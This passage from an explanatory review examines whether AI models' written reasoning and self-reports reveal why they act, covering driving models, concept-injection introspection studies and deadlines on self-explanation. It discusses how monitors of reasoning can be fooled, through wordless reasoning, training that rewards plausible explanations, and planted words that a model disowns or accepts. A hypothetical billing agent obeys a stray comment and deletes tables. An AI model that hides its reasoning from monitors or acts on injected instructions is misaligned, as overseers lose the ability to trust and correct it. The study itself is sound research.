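Text that describes the road accurately may still give the wrong reason for the car's behaviour. Karnik and colleagues built a separate model that reads the camera images and the unfinished reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The separate model predicts whether the reasoning will turn out correct and, if not, steers it towards better wording. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, but it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. Given correct text, it slowed down.

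Overall, steering raised the share of correct passages from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, it reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%. Steering took 81% more computing time, or about 2.3 seconds for each step. The fall in collisions is good evidence that Alpamayo uses its text. But a passage counted as correct if another AI model rated it as an accurate description of the scene that proposed suitable behaviour. CW-Net's explanation that there was a vehicle nearby would fail that test because the vehicle didn't exist, although the explanation may have given the real reason for the stop.

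*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the results of its movements. Closing that gap would make the robot more predictable, but, as with ORION's high agreement rate, it wouldn't show that the plan caused the movements.

### Why the billing agent's text may be more reliable

Most of these experiments concern robots, which can often work out the next movement from the latest image. A software agent on a long job depends more on what it has written. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as "memory-less functions", so the model can use a conclusion it reached an hour ago only if something in the harness's record preserves it. If the billing agent had to compare 40 tables before choosing an order in which to copy them, it would probably use its notes on those tables to make the choice.

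Trinh and colleagues cite a more general version of this argument by Emmons and colleagues. If a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the steps it needs must appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. In their experiment on text tasks, forcing a wrong intermediate step into the reasoning changed the final answer to match.

The argument covers only the steps that the model has to write down. It doesn't cover a motive that fits into a single pass through the network, such as a preference for the quickest fix. The agent could arrive at the same unwritten preference each time it read the record. The argument also weakens as models improve, because they can do more of the reasoning in their activations.

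Lindsey noted that this is already happening with Claude Mythos 5.2. In the calculator experiment, only the descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it had noticed the tool's error. Wordless reasoning needn't be meant to conceal anything. ERVLA's designers, for example, removed the text because the robot worked better without it.

### Training that rewards good-looking reasons

If training rewards only the result, an agent's written reasoning can stay poor while its behaviour improves. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The planned path often became more accurate even where the reasoning was unchanged or worse.

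One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the path. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its justification follows from the description, its decision follows from the justification, and its path carries out both the decision and the justification. When they added the critic's score to the reward, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% when they rewarded only accurate paths, but the average path error rose by about 4%. In the scenes with added hazards, the model trained with the critic gave a suitable path for the stated reason 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes out of only 66.

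Such training can make an explanation look better without making it faithful. The critic learned from Gemini's judgements of consistency, so it rewards the model for text that Gemini would judge consistent. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check while computing its path without using the text. After this training, agreement between words and actions is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the model has been trained to produce that agreement.

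But the training may also make a model's actions depend on its reasoning. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning and driving agree, and Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing its reasoning text had three to five times as much effect as in Alpamayo R1, which lacked this training. They credit the training, though the newer model also had more data and a stronger underlying network. DeepThinkVLA's training had a similar aim but much less effect. *Mind to Hand* (Astribot Team, 2025) describes another robot model, Lumo-1, whose last training stage rewards consistency between reasoning and movement. An editing test would show whether this makes its movement depend on its reasoning.

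Nguyen and colleagues point out that a car that follows its written reasoning will also act on the mistakes in it, as the collisions with the pedestrian showed. They also note that ignoring the text avoids this problem, but the car then can't use the text to explain its actions. A designer might let the text make the car more cautious but never less, so that a false "road is clear" couldn't cancel braking that the cameras had triggered. The text would then explain some of the braking and none of the decisions to drive on.

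Alarming text from the billing agent is worth acting on even if it turns out not to be the cause of the agent's behavior, because pausing the agent does much less harm than a damaged database. Reassuring text deserves less weight. The engineer can test the text by restarting the agent from the same record on a spare copy of the database, replacing the note about mismatched columns with one that says the columns match, and seeing whether the agent still alters the old tables. If it does so in most of several runs, the mismatch probably wasn't the reason. The passenger in the braking car can't rerun the situation, so the car's engineers have to do these tests in advance, and a result for a blocked lane may not hold for a pedestrian at the kerb.

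## Whether language models can report their own internal states

The passenger in the braking car can't rerun the scene with edited reasoning, but could ask the car what it was responding to. Language models answer such questions readily. Their training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can give a convincing answer whether or not it has detected anything. To tell whether it has, experimenters need to know what is in the model's activations when they ask, for example by putting something there themselves.

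### Injecting a concept

Lindsey calls this method concept injection. A trial has four steps:

1. The experimenter gives the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and records one layer's activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average for the same request about other words leaves a vector, a list of numbers that represents bread in particular.
2. The experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and will do so on half the trials.
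3. While the model reads the question and replies, the experimenter adds the vector to the same layer.
4. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The experimenter also asks it on trials with nothing added.

changed activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the production versions of Claude never claimed to detect a thought.

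In most of the failures, the model said it noticed nothing. In one, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's response. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported seeing a speck of it.

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't answer yes more often. The model might also claim a detection only because that lets it mention the injected word. But when the instructions allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

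Lindsey's trials produced no false alarms, but they are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%. A model with that rate would get through 100 trials without a false alarm about 5% of the time. If real tampering were rare, most of that model's alarms would be false, as with robots' failure detectors.

Lindsey also notes that models usually fail the test, and that the setting is unlike anything they meet in training or normal use. Researchers can check only the detection and the name of the concept, so when a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", it may be embellishing. The 20% figure is for models from 2025. Among the other Claude models, more capable ones didn't reliably do better, so the result is a poor guide to how the latest models would perform.

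### Disowning a planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use such information without being told about injected thoughts. Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. The experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident.

But Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own if the experimenter had injected the "bread" vector while Claude was reading the sentence. Injecting the vector after the planted word made no difference. Claude therefore seems to check whether the word matches what it had been about to say, not just whether it fits the sentence. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, it peaked just over halfway through the network, in a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts, so the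 two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

A software agent could use this ability to notice that someone had inserted text into its record of its own work. The experiment also shows how to defeat such a check, since the injection made Claude claim to have chosen a word it hadn't. Claude then made up a reason for having thought of the word, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons for choosing their stockings.

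### How much the wording matters

In Lindsey's detection test, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They then asked whether a concept had been injected and measured the probability the model gave to answering "yes". To detect the injection, the model had to rely on the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier text.

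| Instructions | Nothing injected | Concept injected |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with a document on how models might access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

When the model received only the question, an effect was almost impossible to notice from its answers, but its intermediate layers contained a clear signal. Converting those layers' activations into word probabilities showed that the probability of "yes" approached 100% near the end of the network, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

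The document included the abstract of Lindsey's study, so it may have taught the model that claiming introspection was acceptable. But a vaguer question, which asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, worked without the document. That question worked best with a passage of meaningless filler text, which gave an average accuracy of 84% across injected and untouched trials. With Llama-3.3-70B, the document instead reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A developer who tried only one wording and got no detections would have learned little about what the model could do.

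Some of the effect may be general confusion. Injection hardly changed the model's answers to easy factual questions, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this change was larger than the one for the question about injection.

### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection changes the answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found two groups of features:

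- Gate features promote the answer "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
- Evidence carriers, which sit in earlier layers, respond to injected vectors. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to particular kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates.

The model's default answer is therefore "no", and an injection can switch that default off. To test this, the researchers injected concepts but held 200 gates at their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed values without injecting a concept, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

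The default comes from a particular stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers then examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage. A copy trained to imitate good answers still couldn't tell trials with a thought from trials without one. The first copy that could came from preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. When the researchers ran this stage themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained the model to imitate only the better answers, the false-alarm rate was 13.5 points higher than the detection rate. The subject of the answers mattered little, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning from the contrast between better and worse answers.

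Other training hides the ability. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also suppressed true reports. When they removed the pattern of activations that drives Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the model, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They describe work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model for the task and reached 95.5% detection, also without false alarms. A model that wasn't trained for the task may therefore score below what it could achieve with training, though training may also create an ability that wasn't there before.

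### Finding where the change was

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a harder task. They injected a vector at one of ten marked places in a text, or at none, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Only its first token counted, so it couldn't use its own writing to help. Three open models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the places. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. The injected concepts had already worked well in preliminary tests, so scores for ordinary concepts would be lower.

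The researchers looked for the cause among attention heads, the components that let a network draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a place, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influenced which place it named. In one test, they gave the gate heads outputs from a trial with an injection at one place and the router heads outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The model named the place from the router heads' trial about 38% to 40% of the time and the place from the gate heads' trial 3% to 5% of the time.

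Macar and colleagues found that disabling attention in any single layer hardly affected detection. This may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' results, because Zou and colleagues changed many heads together, and naming a place requires the network to carry information between tokens. Both studies found that one mechanism determines whether the network reports a change and another fills in the details.

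A model's ability to locate a change in its activations may be weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a simple probe could find the same information. They added a vector four times the size of typical activations to OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences. They then compared the model's answer about which sentence had been altered with that of a probe reading a later layer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

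| Model | Layer altered | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the information was present but the model couldn't report it. The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the network's weights were still random. An injection of this size leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to read. A model that learns to report such a trace has learned something about its own state, but it may still be unable to report subtler facts, such as why it chose one plan over another. Rubin and colleagues neither show that the model uses the same trace as the probe nor rule out introspection.

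The base model's score of 89.6% also shows that a model can locate a change without preference training. This doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, because choosing one of nine sentences doesn't require deciding whether a change occurred.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

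The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things resembling the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, such as "violin" for "trumpet". Lindsey had seen something similar when injecting random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 detected a few of them and named words with no apparent pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

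On this view, models sometimes guess correctly because the injected vector makes them more likely to say a word such as "bread", which then often comes out when they need a noun to finish a sentence. Consistent with this, Lederman and Mahowald found that models named far fewer concepts correctly if the injection stopped before the reply. Making the model say the concept's name beforehand also improved identification more than detection. At one layer, Qwen's correct identifications rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points.

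The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are harder to explain. Their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine after the injection had stopped. In the best condition, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may still have made the right word more likely, without the model recognising anything. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

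They also tested whether models would make other strange claims under injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At the other layers, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in up to 29% of answers at one setting. It claimed to have received an injected thought more often than it made any of these false claims, so some detection remains after the controls, but less than the headline rates suggest.

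A self-driving car with this kind of introspection could correctly report that its internal state was unusual, but wrongly attribute this to a pedestrian who wasn't there.

### Clues in the input

Singh and colleagues examined another kind of experiment, in which a model has to predict labels calculated from its own activations. In one design, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model is given sentences about everyday behaviour, each labelled according to whether a certain pattern of the model's activations was strong or weak. It then has to label a new sentence. Success may not show that the model has access to its activations, because the labels may also follow something visible in the text, such as whether the behaviour is wrong.

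Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on representations of the words before any layer of the network had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. When the researchers used patterns that had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

A second design, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell how strongly it holds a belief. For example, the prompt might present evidence that Rome, not Paris, is the capital of France. The model then has to identify which of three levels its internal preference for Paris falls into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50%. With Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

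The models may have had access to their activations, but these results show that the original experiments can't establish it, because a model could reach the same answers from the text alone. The injection tests avoid this problem because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything.

### "Gaslight" trials

After an injection, somebody has changed the model's activations, and something about its state is unusual. To separate these two facts, Singh and colleagues ran what they call gaslight trials. They left the activations alone and told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

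Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought on gaslight trials. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed close to chance and mostly answered that its activations had been manipulated. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Claude might do better, but the researchers had no access to the versions Lindsey tested.

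These trials count against the claim that the models detect tampering in particular, but the models may still detect something about themselves. The prompt, like tampering, pushes the model's activations towards a concept. The model could detect the result without knowing its cause, as a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its own states without knowing their origin. But they make the stronger claim that a system can detect an irregularity without representing its own state, so detecting one doesn't meet their second condition for introspection.

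Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside oneself is already introspective access, provided the report is grounded, internal and not just the injected concept put into words. Requiring the model to say where the concept was injected helps to meet the last condition, because a vector for "bread" doesn't contain the answer "six".

I think the reply succeeds under the working definition of introspection. It doesn't meet the requirement for a second-order representation, and neither circuit study shows one. A feature that suppresses a default "no" could respond to an internal state the way a smoke alarm responds to smoke, without representing that the model is in that state.

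An alarm of this kind could still help the engineer with the billing agent. A stray comment that the agent has mistaken for an instruction is much like a gaslight prompt. If the agent reported that something was pushing it towards deleting tables, the engineer could stop it and look for the source, though the agent's account of that source would be weak evidence.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

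Experimenters can also ask a model what it would do and then check, without changing its activations. Binder and colleagues, whose work Lederman and Mahowald summarise, trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even though the second had trained on records of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access.

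But a model could also manage this by silently working out its answer. Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, so similarity alone could explain its advantage in predicting itself. They found no further advantage once they took similarity into account. In Lindsey's view, a model does benefit from privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but these experiments don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

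In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models that had no special training in self-prediction. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks, and in the first two the model must make its prediction without written reasoning.

| Task | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own reply | 38% to 60% |
| Predict which side one would take in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it | 54% to 70% |
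| Work out which of five similar questions led to one's own answer | 36% to 61% |
| Guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of oneself | 91% to 99% |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The last task is too easy to distinguish between models. The comparison also does not resolve Song and colleagues' objection, because the other models came from different families or were different versions.

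When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in moral dilemmas after reasoning, its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have hidden access to their longer-term behaviour. Their own analysis suggests a simpler explanation: the model may have predicted well because the question made it consider the dilemma more carefully. When they asked Qwen3 32B for a prediction, it spread its attention over more of the dilemma, which they think led to a more careful analysis.

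Passengers and engineers want to know what influenced a decision more than they want predictions. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result so far, comes closest to addressing this. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between two flats, for 100 imaginary people. Each person had randomly set importance values for five features. The training data included only examples of choices based on these values, not the values themselves.

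The models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated with the weights that drove their choices, at 0.54 and 0.50 (1 would be perfect). Versions that hadn't been trained to use those weights couldn't guess them. Training the models to report accurately raised the correlations to about 0.75 and also helped them report preferences that nobody had trained into them.

This shows that a model can learn to describe what generally influences its choices without observing itself choose. It may have stored a fact such as "I care about ceiling height" and retrieved it when asked. Such a report could be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular decision. For example, a self-driving car asked why it braked might correctly report that it gives great weight to pedestrians, even though a faulty sensor had made it brake.

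### Which contents can be put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can report some of their internal processes but not others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the study by comparing models to people, who can describe a plan for a shopping trip but not how their brain adjusts their posture. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share information through a small common workspace, and people can report only what reaches it.

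The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at one layer affects what the model says now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words the model is ready to use. The average picks out concepts the model could mention in many situations, rather than ones that happen to affect the next word in one sentence.

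In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced the "soccer" part of the activations with "rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby.

They then split each concept's vector into a part that the lens could express with a few words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping in another concept's first part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and this effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the first part in later layers. A model therefore seems unable to directly report most of what it represents about a concept.

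The researchers also repeated the injection test with newer models than Lindsey's, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials, but the researchers had already written into its reply a claim that it had detected a thought. The test therefore measured only whether the model could name the thought, so the result can't be compared with Lindsey's 20%, which also required the model to notice it. Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant".

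The study also shows that a model can use information that it isn't ready to report. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective. They also asked what part of speech came next. Claude used the passage's grammar to answer both questions, but the lens showed the word "adjective" in the workspace only for the second.

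This is a problem for anyone who questions a machine after it has acted, because the question may bring information into the workspace that wasn't there during the decision. The answer would then describe a state that the question helped to create. The car might be unable to report the pattern that made it brake, and instead report whatever the passenger's question had brought into the workspace.

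The workspace holds things a model is prepared to say, but it also affects how the model reasons and behaves. When the researchers suppressed it, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations even when nobody interrupted it. Removing words such as "honest" from its workspace mostly undid the improvement.

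The lens is approximate and, in its basic form, misses concepts that take more than one token to write. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace involves any experience. They also note that, unlike the brain, the model has no loops sending information back to earlier stages within a single pass. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

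### Agents at work and robots

The injection experiments used short exchanges, and most told the model what to look for. An agent working on a task would have to notice a problem without being told to look for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of its answers in the 50 injected trials suggested that it had noticed the concept. Macar and colleagues also found fewer detections and more false alarms when they didn't explain the set-up. Zou and colleagues leave unprompted reports to future work.

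Some states that would matter to an agent do reach the workspace. The lens showed Sonnet 4.5 registering a bug in code it was reading and recognising that suspicious search results contained planted instructions. Both findings are outside readings rather than reports by the model. They show that the model had the information in a form it could put into words, but they don't show that it would have warned anyone.

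None of the injection experiments used a robot or a driving model. Even if one did and succeeded, it would show only that the machine can detect an artificial disturbance. A more useful test would use causes that occur in normal operation. For example, engineers could make a simulated car brake in the same visible scene because of either a wheel-sensor fault or a false radar echo. They could then check whether the car reported the right cause more often than a second model that saw only the camera images and the braking.

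## Limits of time and logic on self-inspection

Even if an autonomous car could always identify why it braked, it would have to produce an explanation while the information was still useful. Generating the explanation takes time, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. Philosophers and physicists have separately argued that no machine can inspect itself completely, however much time it has.

### Hard and soft deadlines

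Missing a hard deadline counts as a system failure, and in an aircraft's electronic flight controls it could be catastrophic. Missing a soft deadline only makes the result less valuable, as when a hotel booking system responds slowly. A system must meet a hard deadline every time, not just on average, so a controller that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200 fails a hard deadline of 20.

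The braking car faces both kinds of deadline. Its commands must reach the brakes on time at every step, but its explanation can usually wait a little, unless the passenger is about to open the door into traffic.

*Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for four robot models and for OpenVLA, which produces its movements one token at a time. The tests used a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, and a small computer that a robot can carry, the Jetson AGX Orin.

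| Process | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One motor-control step in a task with a lot of physical contact | 33 ms | 30 a second |
| One computation by a robot model, RTX 4090 | 117–396 ms | 2.5–8.5 a second |
| One computation by the same models, Jetson AGX Orin | 304–2,603 ms | 0.4–3.3 a second |
| One token from OpenVLA, RTX 4090 | About 23 ms | About 43 a second |

The four models partly make up for their slowness by producing 8 to 16 future movements in a batch called an action chunk. Sixteen movements at 30 a second last about half a second. The slowest computation on the Jetson takes about five times as long, so a robot that relied on it would run out of movements and have to wait. Even when chunks last long enough, *FASTER* (2026) points out that smooth motion does not guarantee quick reaction, since a robot partway through a chunk is still acting on an old camera image. Faster models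 exist, such as *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which needs 80 milliseconds on the same graphics card, but that is still more than two control steps.

OpenVLA would write words at about the same speed. It also takes about 60 milliseconds to process the image and instruction before producing its first token, so even a one-word explanation would miss a 33-millisecond deadline.

### A two-second explanation

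Suppose a car makes 50 decisions a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. Its language model writes 100 tokens a second, and a full explanation takes 200 tokens:

200 tokens ÷ 100 tokens a second = 2 seconds

2 seconds × 50 decisions a second = 100 decisions

2 seconds × 15 metres a second = 30 metres

The car therefore makes 100 more decisions before it finishes explaining one. At a steady 15 metres a second, it travels 30 metres in that time. If it is braking hard, slowing by 7.5 metres a second every second, it stops after 15 metres, just as the explanation ends. The explanation comes in time to help a passenger decide whether to get out, but too late for anyone to cancel the braking.

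The passenger also has to read the explanation. Two hundred tokens are about 150 words, which take more than half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. "Wheel sensor fault" is perhaps five tokens, which take about 50 milliseconds to write, and a passenger can read it at a glance.

The system could not keep up if it explained every decision in full, because the explanations for each second of driving would take 100 seconds to write. Even one explanation can cause problems if it shares a processor with the controller. If control uses 15 of every 20 milliseconds, the explanation gets the other 5, so two seconds of work take eight. If the explanation runs without interruption instead, the controller misses 100 deadlines. The controller must therefore be able to interrupt the explanation, but not the other way round.

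### Ways to keep up

Like the billing agent, a car could run a probe at every step and write a full explanation only when the probe raises an alarm or somebody asks, but this would leave most decisions unexplained. To answer a passenger who asks about something that happened three seconds ago, the car would also have to keep recent activations, and ten seconds' worth would be 500 sets.

Recording everything and explaining it later avoids that problem. One layer of 4,000 activations, at two bytes each, takes up 8 kilobytes, so saving it 50 times a second produces about 1.4 gigabytes an hour. That is practical for one layer but less so for dozens. Engineers could instead save only the camera images and other inputs, then rerun the network to recover the activations, provided they had the same weights and software and any random numbers the network had used. An investigator could learn a great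 deal from such a recording, but not in time to inform the passenger.

A separate process can write explanations while the controller carries on. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot divided in a similar way, with one process interpreting the scene and another choosing movements at every control step. The second process always reads the latest finished interpretation, never one that is half complete. A process that writes explanations could read finished snapshots of the controller in the same way. It would need extra computing power, and its reports would always be slightly old:

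age of report = time of delivery − time of snapshot

In 43,200 simulated runs, Jung and colleagues had robots start computing the next chunk before finishing the current one. This made the robots up to 3.9 times as fast but lowered their success rate by up to 56 percentage points, because they were acting on older images. A passenger who acts on an old report takes a similar risk. A timestamp on each report would at least show how old it was.

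A machine can sometimes correct for the delay. The robot in *VLASH* (2025) adds the movements it has already committed to onto its current position to estimate where it will be when the next chunk of actions begins. Similarly, a car could report that it will have stopped by the time the passenger finishes reading. This works for the car's own motion, but it can't predict what a pedestrian will do next.

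Finally, the car could explain its plan instead of each movement. A plan such as "let the van pull out" might last three seconds and cover 150 decisions, so an explanation that takes two seconds would keep up. The passenger would not learn why the car braked slightly harder at one moment, but that matters little. The explanation would also miss any action by a faster layer that overrode the plan, such as the safety rules that stopped CW-Net's car for the cyclist, and that is a more serious gap.

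For the sudden stop, it seems best for the car to show a cause of a few words immediately, save a snapshot, and write the full explanation once it has stopped. The short message has to come from a reading of the controller's state, because the car could display a guess just as quickly.

### Choosing how long to inspect

Because self-inspection takes time, a machine needs a rule for when it is worthwhile. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) summarises their definition:

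value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

For a machine with a deadline, the main drawback of self-inspection is delay. Suppose 10% of its planned actions are mistakes that would each cost $100, and it can prevent any mistake it catches. The expected gain per action from inspecting itself is 0.10 × the share of mistakes caught × $100.

| Inspection | Time | Mistakes caught | Gain | Net value, delay at 1 cent a second | Net value, delay at $1 a second | Net value, delay at $10 a second |
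|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.01 s | 50% | $5 | $5.00 | $4.99 | $4.90 |
| Short self-report | 1 s | 70% | $7 | $6.99 | $6.00 | −$3.00 |
| Full explanation | 5 s | 80% | $8 | $7.95 | $3.00 | −$42.00 |

A software agent with hours to spare should write the full explanation, a warehouse robot that loses $1 a second should stop at the short report, and a car in traffic should use only the probe. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a step-by-step version of this rule, which is to continue only if the next unit of thinking is expected to gain more than it costs. The warehouse robot would need four more seconds to go from the short report to the full explanation, which would gain $1 and cost $4.

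By this rule, an inspection has no value if it could not change a decision, whether the machine's or someone else's. For example, a report that comes too late to affect the braking may still stop the passenger from getting out.

When there is a strict cut-off, a late answer may have no effect. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a language model had to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, and the system carried out a default action if the answer came too late. In one case, the model rejected the sample when it answered quickly but accepted it after more thought. The slower answer missed a 2.1-second limit, so the system rejected the sample by default.

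*Late but Valuable* also compares two ways of estimating what thinking is worth under a deadline. One multiplies the average value of all answers by the share that arrive on time. The other pairs each answer's value with its own arrival time. Suppose easy cases take one second and are worth $1, hard cases take three seconds and are worth $9, and both are equally common. With a two-second limit, the first method gives $5 × 0.5, or $2.50. But only the easy answers arrive on time, so the true average across all cases is 50 cents. Self-reports could have the same problem if unusual faults take longest to explain.

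*Finding the Time to Think* treats delay as a change in the agent's situation rather than a fixed penalty. The world keeps changing while the agent plans, so the agent has to act in a different situation from the one it started with. A car travelling at 15 metres a second that inspects itself for one second will act 15 metres further down the road.

A system can also use a simple form of metareasoning to decide whether to speak. Popular Science's *Robots Are Getting A Sense Of Self-Doubt* describes an AI quiz host that Eric Horvitz worked on at Microsoft Research. The host estimated how long its next remark would take to compute and how soon a contestant would probably speak, and stayed silent if the remark would come too late. A car could make a similar estimate and give a five-token explanation instead of a 200-token one when time is short.

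Deciding how long to think also takes time, and a machine could waste more time deciding whether to make that decision. Engineers can avoid this by setting a simple rule in advance, such as always running the probe but writing full explanations only when the car is stationary. Leaving the choice to a language model may work badly, since *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration their thinking across questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes giving models randomly chosen thinking budgets and measuring how often they succeed with each. Engineers could test budgets for self-inspection in the same way.

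### Why a complete self-copy does not fit

The logical objections would apply even to a machine with no deadline. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives an argument based on memory:

1. A machine has N bits of memory, and any of them could affect what it does next.
2. A description that can capture every possible state of the machine needs N bits.
3. The machine needs some of its bits, say M, for another task, such as driving.
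4. That leaves N − M bits for the description, which is too few.

A machine with three bits has eight possible states. If one bit controls the brakes, the other two can hold only four different descriptions of the machine's state. At least two of the eight states must therefore share a description, and the machine cannot distinguish them using the description alone.

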